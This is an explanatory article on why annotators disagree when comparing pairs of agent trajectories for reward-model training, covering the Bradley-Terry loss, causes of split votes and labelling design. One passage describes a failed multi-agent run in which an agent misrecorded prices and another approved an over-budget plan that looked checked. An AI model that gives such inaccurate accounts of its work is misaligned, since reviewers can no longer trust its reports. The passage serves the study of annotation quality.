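# Annotator disagreement in pairwise comparisons of trajectories

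## What a trajectory comparison is and what a reward model learns from it

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent, such as a robot arm, a program playing a video game, or a language model working through a task with software tools. In a trajectory comparison, a person (the annotator) looks at two trajectories and says which is better. Developers collect hundreds or thousands of these answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives each trajectory a numerical score. They then train the agent to get high scores. The method is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. But annotators often disagree about the same pair, and developers have to decide how to train on the conflicting answers.

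Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In 2012, Akrour and colleagues had already worked with preferences over whole trajectories, in problems small enough for hand-coded features, and Wilson and colleagues had put a very similar query to a simulated annotator. Christiano and colleagues scaled this up to neural-network reward models, simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games, using answers from paid contractors who did not know the algorithm. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots came close to agents trained on the true reward. They also used 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, to train a backflip, which had no ready-made reward.

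Comparison is now one approach among several. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 robotic reward models into five families by the question each model's output answers. One family covers the question "Which is better?", while others cover whether a task is done or how far along it is.

### One pair of clips

Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors two segments at a time, each a clip of a trajectory lasting one to two seconds, rather than whole runs. Two trajectories or segments shown together make a pair. The clip length was a compromise. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, and with very short clips the contractors spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

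One of the robots was Hopper, a simulated single leg that moves by jumping. Contractors had written instructions to look first at whether the centre of the robot moves to the right and, if the two clips were "roughly tied" on that, to pick the one where the centre is higher. Two annotators can both follow these instructions and still disagree. Suppose Hopper travels slightly further in the left clip but in a crouch, and stands tall in the right clip. An annotator who notices the difference in distance picks the left clip, while one who regards the distances as roughly tied picks the right clip for its height.

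*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks, none involving robot clips, in which a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes an argument for scores: anyone can sort them into an order, so they must contain everything that comparisons contain, and more. The argument fails because it assumes that people make the same errors when they score as when they compare. For trajectories, Christiano and colleagues say from experience that they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also ran a controlled test with simulated answers, in which fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to scores on the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies a lot. On Atari, neither method was consistently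 better.

### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let the reward model give a reward to every step of a segment, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the totals for the two segments in a pair. The model assumes that an annotator prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

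Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. The formula depends on the rewards only through their difference, $d = R_1 - R_2$, which is called the reward gap. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A total of 3.2 for one clip is therefore meaningful only relative to another clip's total.

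Training then adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded answers. Let $y$ be the target for a pair: 1 if the annotator chose the first segment and 0 if the annotator chose the second. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\,y \log P(1 \succ 2) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1 - P(1 \succ 2)\bigr).$$

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses exactly this loss for pairs of driving trajectories. The loss also works when $y$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and such a target is called a soft label. If 100 people judge one pair and 60 choose the first segment, the average of their 100 separate losses equals the loss for a single soft label of $y = 0.6$.

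The best gap for such a pair takes two lines to find. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - y,$$

which is zero when $\sigma(d) = y$, and therefore when

$$d = \log\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 60/40 split gives 0.41, and a 75/25 split gives 1.10. If every annotator chooses the first segment, then $y = 1$ and the slope is negative at every gap, so a larger gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap is best. In practice the gap stops growing because the same network has to fit all the other pairs, and because developers penalise large weights or stop training early.

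Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version. The Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the divergence between the true preference share and the model's probability. Minimising the loss therefore recovers the true shares if a single set of scores can reproduce all of them.

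That proviso matters because reward gaps have to add up. If 75% of people prefer clip A to clip B and 75% prefer B to clip C, each gap is 1.10, so the gap between A and C is 2.20 and the model has to predict that 90% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75%, no rewards fit all three comparisons exactly, and training produces a compromise. The fit can be worse when preferences form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of work on language models, notes that this can happen when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three clips the same reward, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, even though 75% of people prefer the same clip in each.

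Whether the size of a reward gap matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to get the order right to choose the best of several language-model responses. On that view, a gap of 0.41 is as good as one of 2.20. Training an agent is more demanding. Christiano and colleagues note that the relative size of rewards matters for learning on their robot tasks, and Liang and colleagues make the same distinction between ranking finished runs and giving an agent a reward to optimise. A developer who only wants to filter recordings can therefore tolerate distortions that would harm robot training.

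### What a split vote can mean

Under the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement between annotators gives information about how close two items are in value. Sun and colleagues derive the model's formula from one set of assumptions. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the Bradley-Terry probabilities follow exactly. The derivation was written for language-model responses, but it doesn't depend on the items being text. If the assumptions hold for the Hopper pair, a 60/40 vote measures how close the two clips are. If everyone had agreed, the developer would know which clip had the higher value, but not by how much.

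But people also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the clips are, such as pressing the wrong key or looking away at a crucial moment. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from trajectory comparisons, separates the two kinds of error by simulating annotators. Its "Stoc" annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. Its "Mistake" annotator picks the clip with the lower true reward 10% of the time, however large the gap. The paper tested two learning algorithms, and both often did poorly with either annotator.

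If a developer collected many votes from the "Mistake" annotator, every pair would split 90/10, whether the true gap was 0.1 or 50, and the formula would assign each pair a gap of 2.20. Real annotators presumably make both kinds of error, so a 75/25 split may reflect a true gap of about 1.10 or a much larger one that a quarter of the annotators missed.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$ and caps it at 95%. This barely changes the gap implied by a 60/40 split, from 0.41 to 0.45, but it raises the gap implied by a 90/10 split from 2.20 to 2.83. Assuming 5% instead would give different gaps from the same votes.

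Annotators can also split because they want different things. If 60% of them always prefer the faster robot and 40% always prefer the steadier one, the vote is 60/40. It is also 60/40, on average, if every annotator picks the faster robot 60% of the time. The gap is 0.41 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more items are needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on who judged which pairs and on the developer's choice of loss.

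With one label per pair, the developer cannot see how annotators would split. A single "first" label for the Hopper pair is recorded as $y = 1$ whether all annotators would agree, 60% would agree, or the annotator misclicked. This is normal in language-model work, where, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response usually appears in only one comparison.

Data with only one answer per pair can still train a usable model, because the network pools similar pairs. If it treats 1,000 pairs as near-copies of the Hopper pair, and 600 of the answers favour the faster clip, the fitted gap will be close to 0.41, just as if 1,000 people had judged one pair. But nobody can then check whether the true gap is small, the annotators were careless, or the 1,000 pairs were actually alike. Collecting several votes on the same pair makes the split visible, but finding its cause requires further checks, such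 as showing the same annotator the same pair again.

### What the annotator can answer

So far the annotator has had two possible answers, but the contractors in 2017 had four, one on each arrow key: left clip, right clip, "tie" and "can't tell". A tie means that the annotator judged the clips equally good, while "can't tell" means that the annotator was unable to judge. According to the instructions for Pendulum, a task in which a swinging rod should point upwards, contractors should expect many ties where the rod had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers where it had swung off the edge of the screen.

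Christiano and colleagues left cannot-tell answers out of the data and stored a tie as $y = 0.5$, which pulls the gap towards zero. The loss therefore does not distinguish a tie from a "first" and a "second" given by two people who each saw a clear winner.

Other projects set different rules for skips and ties. Lee and colleagues also let their simulated annotators skip a pair, but they do so when neither segment contains much of the desired behaviour. A human annotator could see that clearly and might call the pair a tie. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which uses an AI model as its annotator, keeps ties rare by allowing them only when both videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion". Lambert describes scales that ask how much better one response is, some with an even number of steps so that no tie is possible. He adds that developers often reduce the graded answers to a simple first-or-second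 label before training.

Anyone planning a labelling round therefore has to decide what to collect. The same budget buys one answer each on 5,000 pairs or five answers each on 1,000, and the response options determine which kinds of doubt annotators can express. The developer then has to decide how to use the answers in training. Suppose five people judge the Hopper pair and three choose the left clip. Training on the majority label, $y = 1$, pushes the gap upwards without limit. Training on the vote share, $y = 0.6$, moves the gap towards 0.41, although with only five votes the standard error of that figure is about 0.9. The developer can also leave the pair out of training.

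## Why annotators disagree about the same pair

When annotators give different answers about the same pair (a split pair), how a developer should respond depends on why they disagreed. The two clips may be too similar to tell apart, or the annotators may want different things from the agent. They may be answering different questions without realising it, or one of them may have missed something in a long recording. Some answers are slips, and some express no preference. A developer can't tell which of these happened from the vote count alone.

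### The trajectories are nearly equal

People make more mistakes when two clips are close in value. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *S-EPOA* with simulated robots, where the simulator's own reward function gives every clip a true return (the total reward it collects). Labellers watched two 1.5-second clips and picked the one that better met a written instruction, such as that a simulated cheetah should run as fast as possible. The researchers used 60 pairs at each size of difference in true return, and labellers chose the clip with the higher return less often as the difference shrank.

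The paper's authors did the labelling themselves, and they knew the tasks well and knew what they expected to find. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain, because with 60 pairs per point, a match rate of 75% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. But contractors who know the tasks less well would presumably make more mistakes.

The experiment compares people with the simulator rather than with each other, but these errors also make annotators disagree with each other. If two annotators each match the true order 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of pairs. If each matches it 70% of the time, they agree on only 58%, not much more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

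Developers often make this worse by how they choose pairs. Because labels are expensive, many developers train several reward models on the same data and ask people to label the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. Mu and colleagues show that this rule favours near-equal pairs if each model's estimate of a clip's return is the true value plus random error of a fixed size. This happens because the logistic function is steepest where the reward gap is zero. Suppose two models misjudge a gap by 0.5 in opposite directions. If the true gap is 0, they predict 38% and 62%, a difference of 24 points. If the true gap is 3, they predict 92% and 97%, a difference of only 5 points. Annotators therefore get the first pair, even though the models' errors about the gap are the same size in both cases.

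The assumption of a fixed error size is strong. Real models also disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, where the true gap may be large, and finding such behaviour is a good reason to use the rule. Mu and colleagues also counted close pairs directly, without this assumption. They treated a pair as too close if the two full runs behind it differed in return by less than 30% of the agent's recent average. On four simulated tasks, only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by model disagreement were far enough apart. Their own method, which also favours pairs that show different behaviours, raised this to between 29% and 48%. The comparison has no figure for randomly chosen pairs, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the selection rule and how much from agents whose runs are all alike.

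Anyone judging a dataset should ask how the developer chose the pairs. Annotators with 65% raw agreement on pairs selected for model disagreement might agree far more often on random pairs from the same agent.

In a simulator, a developer can check for this cause by plotting the share of split pairs against the difference in true return. On a real robot, the gap predicted by a reward model trained on other pairs is a rough substitute. If near-equality is the cause, splits will be concentrated at small gaps, and annotators will often change their own answers when they see the same pair again. Extra votes can measure how close the clips are, but it takes nearly 400 to distinguish a true 55/45 split, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.20, from an even one at the usual 95% confidence.

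### They weigh criteria differently

Annotators can see the same things in two clips and still rank them differently, without either being mistaken, because they weigh the criteria differently. Suppose two annotators agree that robot A deserves 8 points for speed and 4 for steadiness, while robot B deserves 6 and 7. The first annotator puts 70% of the weight on speed and prefers A, 6.8 to 6.3. The second weighs the two criteria equally and prefers B, 6.5 to 6.0.

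Written instructions can settle the order of the criteria, but researchers don't all choose the same order. Christiano and colleagues told annotators to judge Hopper, the one-legged robot, first by distance and then by height. For Walker, another simulated robot, Mu and colleagues put standing upright first and speed second. A robot that moves fast in a crouch would tend to win under the first instructions and lose under the second. If researchers who have thought about the task differ on the order, annotators without instructions probably will too.

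This argument rests on examples, not on a measurement of how often weights differ. In related work on language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Phrases such as "drives better" or "walks more naturally" are at least as open to interpretation.

Ghafouri and colleagues separate differences in values from differences in how people read the question, because the two call for different responses. If annotators want different things, the developer may need a reward model that represents more than one group. If they read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. One way to tell is to define the word and ask the same people again. If they now agree, the disagreement was about wording, but if they still disagree, it is more likely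 to be about values.

To find out whether annotators disagree because they weigh criteria differently, the developer has to compare their choices across many pairs. Showing an annotator the same pair twice won't reveal this, since a person who always puts speed first will give the same answer both times. On 20 pairs where one robot is faster and the other is steadier, one annotator might choose the faster robot 18 times and another only 4 times. If the two agree whenever one robot is both faster and steadier, they are almost certainly weighing the criteria differently. Hiring more annotators gives a better estimate of how many people hold each view, but the majority label will still ignore the smaller group on every pair where speed and steadiness conflict.

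### They judge different things

Two annotators who agree completely about what the agent should achieve can still disagree about a pair because one judges what happened in each clip and the other judges how well the agent acted. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) expressed these two ways of judging as competing mathematical models in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

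The usual assumption is that annotators compare partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. This is the total $R$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. It takes no account of the situation in which the clip starts or ends. The alternative is that annotators compare regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an agent could still expect from state $s$ if it acted perfectly from then on. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

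$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr).$$

The first term is what the agent could have had when the clip began. The bracket is what it collected plus what it can still get. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it. Under this model the annotator prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

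Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The paper gives no rewards for this pair, but suppose a scrape scores −5 points, a crash scores −50, and a safe car scores an expected 10 points from then on.

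| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start, $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ | 10 | 5 |
| Reward inside the clip, $R$ | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible total from the end, $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ | −50 | 10 |
| Regret | 10 − (0 − 50) = 60 | 5 − (−5 + 10) = 0 |

Given the same rewards, the partial-return model predicts that an annotator will prefer the car that is about to crash with probability $\sigma(5)$, or 99%, while the regret model predicts with near certainty that the annotator will prefer the car that escapes.

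Most people would surely choose the escape, and the regret model also did better on human preferences that Knox and colleagues collected in a grid-world driving task. It predicted the answers better than the partial-return model and produced reward functions that led to better behaviour. But the regret model requires more skill from the annotator, who has to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues note that this assumption is weaker where the annotator has less expertise. A novice watching a surgical robot may have to judge mostly by the visible result.

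Annotators can also disagree about how to treat luck. If an agent buys a lottery ticket and wins, an annotator who judges results will be pleased, while one who judges decisions will call it a bad purchase. Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck by defining regret step by step, comparing each action's expected result with that of the best action. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, add a model that includes luck. It scores a clip by adding the reward the agent collected to the change in its prospects between the start and the end. The two models give the same result when nothing is random, but they can rank a lucky gamble and a sensible choice in opposite orders.

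The same paper provides the best evidence that a developer can influence which of these things annotators judge. The researchers tried three interventions. First, they showed people the calculated partial return or regret of each clip, and the answers then followed the chosen model closely. A real project can't do this because it would need to know the reward function already. Second, they trained people to follow one of the models, which worked well on the training task. When people had to apply that training to a new task, however, their answers failed to follow one of the models, possibly because the process had tired them. Third, they changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. Rewording is easy enough to try, but a developer should test it on a small sample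 before relying on it.

Another option is to show complete runs. If the effects of actions are predictable and both trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state, the start and end values cancel and

$$\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1 = R_1 - R_2,$$

so that partial return and regret give identical predictions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) chose full trajectories partly for this reason in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They acknowledge a cost, which is that a single verdict on a long run gives the reward model little help in working out which moments were good or bad. For a human annotator, a complete run also takes longer to watch and is harder to remember.

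Annotators may also differ in what they expect the agent to do next. Regret compares the agent with a perfect one, but annotators know that the agent in training is imperfect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) proposes that people judge each action by how well they think the agent would do after taking it. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the short road saves time worth 10 points and a fall loses 200. An annotator who thinks the car has a 1% chance of falling expects to gain 8 points from the cliff road, while one who thinks the chance is 10% expects to lose 10. They choose differently even though they care equally about time and safety.

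To test whether such beliefs affect real answers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one on the same road. People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairings of one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash was more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen the safe driving. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

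Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey would be, because differences in how much people value speed should balance out across the groups. But the researchers excluded 121 of the 259 participants, 113 through attention and quality checks and 8 at random to make the groups equal, and analysed only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Another possible explanation is that watching a crash makes people more cautious in general, whatever they believe about this car. The participants' written comments suggest that the crash video lowered their opinion of the car, which supports the researchers' interpretation but doesn't rule out general caution.

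Wrong beliefs about the agent can harm training as well as agreement. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that sometimes moves at random in a grid with cliffs, and labellers who assumed different rates of random moves. In three of the four settings, the agent did best when the labeller assumed the correct rate. In the fourth, the agent moved at random 10% of the time but did better with a labeller who assumed no random moves.

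When annotators judge different things, their stated reasons usually show it. One will write that the car got further and another that it was about to crash. The splits should also cluster on pairs whose clips end in very different situations, or where luck affected the outcome. A developer can extend the clips in a sample of these pairs by a few seconds and see whether the votes converge. To test whether annotators disagree because they hold different beliefs about the agent, the developer can show them recent footage of it and ask again. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing such footage throughout labelling, so that annotators' expectations stay current as the agent improves. If the developer adds annotators without taking any of these steps, the vote share will reflect how many people happened to interpret the task each way.

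### Long trajectories are hard to read

A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps to plan a trip or repair a program, whereas a clip of a walking robot lasts a second or two. An annotator comparing the agent's trajectories has to find the few steps that matter, and two annotators may not find the same ones.

The clearest figures come from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs by language-model agents, averaging 156 steps each. Annotators read one run at a time rather than comparing pairs. In each run, they marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired, and the workflow role responsible, such as the planner or the hotel-booking agent. The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run.

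More than one person annotated 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of annotations. The two annotators chose exactly the same step in 40.3% of pairs and the same role in 66.1%. Their chosen steps were within five of each other in only 50.3% of pairs, including the exact matches, and were more than 20 apart in 38.1%. When the annotators blamed different roles, the median distance between their chosen steps was 42. These distances suggest that many annotators had quite different accounts of what went wrong.

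One of the failed runs shows how this can happen. A user wanted a three-day trip for at most $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as totals for two nights, including $317 for the apartment it later recommended. Another agent approved the budget. The manager then corrected a separate arithmetic error, which made the budget look carefully checked. Two nights actually cost $634, so with $596 of flights the trip came to $1,230 before food. An annotator who reads the final plan and sees the approval could easily prefer this run to an honest but less polished one, while an annotator who checks the apartment's price would prefer the honest run.

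We can't use the 40.3% figure to estimate agreement on pairwise comparisons. An annotator choosing among 156 steps has many more ways to disagree than one choosing between two runs. Two people might also blame different steps but still agree on which run was better, especially if only one run finished the task. On the other hand, a comparison requires an annotator to understand two runs instead of one, and most labelling budgets allow much less than half an hour for each. Still, trained readers who aren't rushed often explain the same long record differently, and that finding does carry over to comparisons.

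Signs of this problem include disagreement that rises with run length, annotators who cite different steps when asked for their evidence, and answers that arrive faster than anyone could have read both runs. Zhang and colleagues required a written rationale with every annotation and gave annotators factual summaries to help them navigate the runs. Before the main round, they held a practice round on 100 runs, where exact agreement on the step was only 24.7%. Agreement was higher in the main round. The practice may have helped, though the two rounds used different runs. Where annotations conflicted, two experts went back to the original record instead of counting votes.

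A larger panel helps only if most of its members would find the step that decides which run is better. Suppose that annotators who find it choose the right run and those who miss it choose the wrong one. If each has a 70% chance of finding it, the majority of five independent annotators is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, less often than a single annotator would be.

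### Some answers are slips or express no preference

Slips, like those of the "Mistake" annotator in *B-Pref*, can happen on any pair, and taking the majority of several votes corrects most of them. If each of three annotators independently slips 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on fewer than 3% of pairs. A slip usually appears as a single dissenting vote on a pair with an obvious winner, and the annotator will normally correct it when shown the pair again.

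Answers from people who have no preference to record are harder to deal with. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such answers are common in human feedback on language models. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that many people answer political questions on which they have no opinion and give a different answer a few months later. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever comes to mind, so a question worded differently can bring up different considerations and produce a different answer.

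The evidence comes from two datasets in which people scored language-model prompts or responses from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator saw the model answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored the responses 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of the same request.

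The researchers then examined 44 cases in which an annotator scored the identical item twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as having no preference behind the score and 14 as preferences the annotator constructed on the spot. These proportions apply only to inconsistent answers, because the researchers had already set the consistent ones aside. The proportions also depend on the researchers' judgment of which items could support a real preference, which is easy for "Hello" but would be less clear for many other items.

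If an annotator's inconsistency is random noise, it averages out, and a soft label of 0.75 describes someone who prefers clip A three times out of four fairly well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some constructed preferences, but they argue that the inconsistency in their data leans in one direction. Annotators with above-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this substantial effect may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They add that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

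These rates don't apply directly to trajectory comparisons. A score can move by 15 points without changing which of two items ranks higher, and most people can probably see which of two robots has fallen over. The argument is most plausible for pairs that give an annotator nothing to judge. Early in training, both clips may show a robot arm twitching at random far from the object. If the interface requires a choice, annotators will make one anyway, perhaps by picking the clip on the left or the one with more movement. Picking the left clip adds noise if the interface places clips on random sides. Picking the clip with more movement trains the reward model to value twitching, and the effect gets stronger as more annotators share the habit.

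The main way to detect answers given when there was nothing to judge is to repeat pairs, along with checking whether an annotator's choices follow the side of the screen or the wording of the question. Annotators may well change their answers on near-equal pairs too, but they can usually say what they were looking for, and a slower replay may help them find it. A slower replay won't help on a pair with nothing to judge.

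### Matching the cause to a remedy

A good first step is to show annotators a few dozen of the pairs they disagreed about again. If they change their answers, they probably disagreed because the two trajectories were nearly equal, someone made a slip, or someone had no preference. If they repeat their answers, they probably used different criteria, answered different questions or held different beliefs, and the developer should ask for their reasons. Long trajectories can produce either result, because a person may overlook the same step twice or notice it only the second time.

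| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy | Will more annotators cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal trajectories | Splits concentrate at small reward gaps | Choose pairs that are further apart, or record the closeness as a tie or soft label | No, but they measure how close the pair is |
| Different weights on criteria | Annotators repeat their own answers but oppose each other whenever two criteria conflict | State the order of the criteria, or decide whose priorities the model should represent | No |
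| Judging results or judging decisions | Reasons refer to different things, and votes move when the clip is longer or the question changes | Reword the question, train annotators, or show complete runs | No |
| Different beliefs about the agent | Reasons mention what the agent might do next | Show annotators how the current agent behaves | No |
| Long trajectories | Annotators cite different steps, and splits increase with length | Allow more time, provide summaries, require evidence and send conflicts to an expert | Only if most annotators would find the decisive step |
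| Slips | One dissenting vote on a pair with an obvious winner | Take a majority vote or ask the annotator again | Yes, if the slips are independent |
| No stable preference | Answers change on repetition, or follow screen position or wording | Offer a cannot-tell answer and leave out pairs with nothing to judge | No |

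## Planning the labelling round so that disagreement can be measured

Most of the signs in this table only show up if the developer has planned for them. For example, the developer can only check whether annotators repeat their own answers if some of them saw a pair twice. The precautions below are mostly easy to arrange before labelling starts, and several are impossible to add afterwards.

### Give some pairs to several annotators

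To calculate agreement, a developer needs an overlap set, a group of pairs that deliberately go to more than one annotator.

*AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 4,000 labels for each of three simulated robots from 100 crowd workers, who compared three-second clips on separate attributes such as speed, height and "humanness" (how much the robot moved like a person). No two workers saw the same pairs, so the researchers had to make up for the missing overlap after labelling had finished. They could check the speed and height labels against the simulator, and about 85% matched, but the simulator has no true value for humanness.

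They therefore asked former annotators to come back. Three agreed, and each judged the same 100 pairs of clips of Walker, the two-legged robot.

| Attribute | All three gave the same answer | Same, after excluding "equivalent" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
| Left-right leg preference | 79% | 97% |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% |

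Excluding "equivalent" answers raised every figure by 12 to 18 points. If the researchers did this by dropping every pair that anyone marked "equivalent", at least half the disagreements on each attribute involved someone who saw no difference. A developer who plans to discard ties can use the right-hand column, but one who trains on ties needs the left. Humanness has the lowest figure in both columns, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its abstract nature and people's differing criteria.

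These figures come from three volunteers out of 100, who may have been more careful than the rest. With 100 pairs, the 72% also has a margin of error of about 9 points. An overlap set inside the original round would have included typical workers under normal working conditions.

The developer should draw the overlap pairs at random from the pool that supplies the training pairs, before anyone knows which are hard. *UVE* (2025), a benchmark of AI-generated videos, kept only the pairs that its authors felt confident labelling. Three other people then judged a random subset of these. The resulting kappa of 0.803, a high value for chance-corrected agreement, therefore applies only to pairs that someone had already found easy. The developer should also vary which annotators share a pair, because a fixed trio may agree with each other and differ from everyone else.

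### Show some pairs twice

Test-retest consistency is how often an annotator gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. It's the most direct way to separate lasting differences between people from noise, but researchers rarely measure it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research.

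If, for any given pair, every annotator has the same chance of choosing the left clip, two annotators will agree with each other as often as one annotator agrees with themselves when judging the same pair twice. If they agree with each other less often than that, they differ in some lasting way.

A simple model turns this into an estimate. Assume that each annotator has a fixed favourite in every pair and picks the other clip by mistake at a constant rate. Let $r$ be the rate at which annotators repeat their own answers, $b$ the rate at which two annotators agree, and $s$ the share of pairs on which they have the same favourite. Two annotators with different favourites agree only when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens at rate $1-r$. So

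$$b = s\,r + (1-s)(1-r), \qquad s = \frac{b+r-1}{2r-1}.$$

If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and each repeats their own answers 82% of the time, $s$ is 0.81, so their preferences differ on about 19% of pairs. If they repeat their own answers only 70% of the time, $s$ is 1, and noise explains all the disagreement. These estimates are rough because, in practice, mistakes cluster on close pairs.

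*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) used repeated scenes to separate personal preference from noise, a problem that also arises when comparing trajectories. The researchers asked ten people what a robot should do in 1,800 everyday scenes, with five candidate actions for each scene and permission to choose more than one. They had picked the ten from 20 volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed most, so disagreement between them was expected and couldn't be used to judge the quality of their answers. To check quality, the researchers showed everyone the same 20 scenes a second time, without marking them as repeats, and counted how many decisions to select or reject an action stayed the same.

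The researchers then gave more consistent participants more weight in the overall results. I would be wary of copying that step, because someone who always selects the first action on the list would be perfectly consistent.

The gap between the two showings matters because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts compare Chinese paintings for the PPaint dataset. Each expert saw 30 pairs again after at least ten others, and gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Ten pairs took about four minutes, so memory may have raised these rates.

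In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of language-model responses after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The researchers then used only the "much better" answers for their reward model, which left 291 pairs. That is a large cut to base on 75 repeats, because the 15-point difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 11 points and could easily be chance.

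The developer should swap the two clips in half of the repeats. If every repeat is swapped, a changed answer could come from either the passage of time or the new order. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures consistency over time and consistency across presentation order separately, because a failure of the second suggests that the annotator isn't really doing the task. A few pairs made of two identical clips are also useful, because an annotator who sees a clear winner in one of them isn't watching. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used pairs of identical language-model responses in the same way.

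### Randomise the sides and hide the agents

Individual experts in PPaint chose painting A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. Figures like these are hard to interpret without knowing how the paintings were assigned to sides A and B. The better painting may have been on side A more often, or the experts may have favoured that side.

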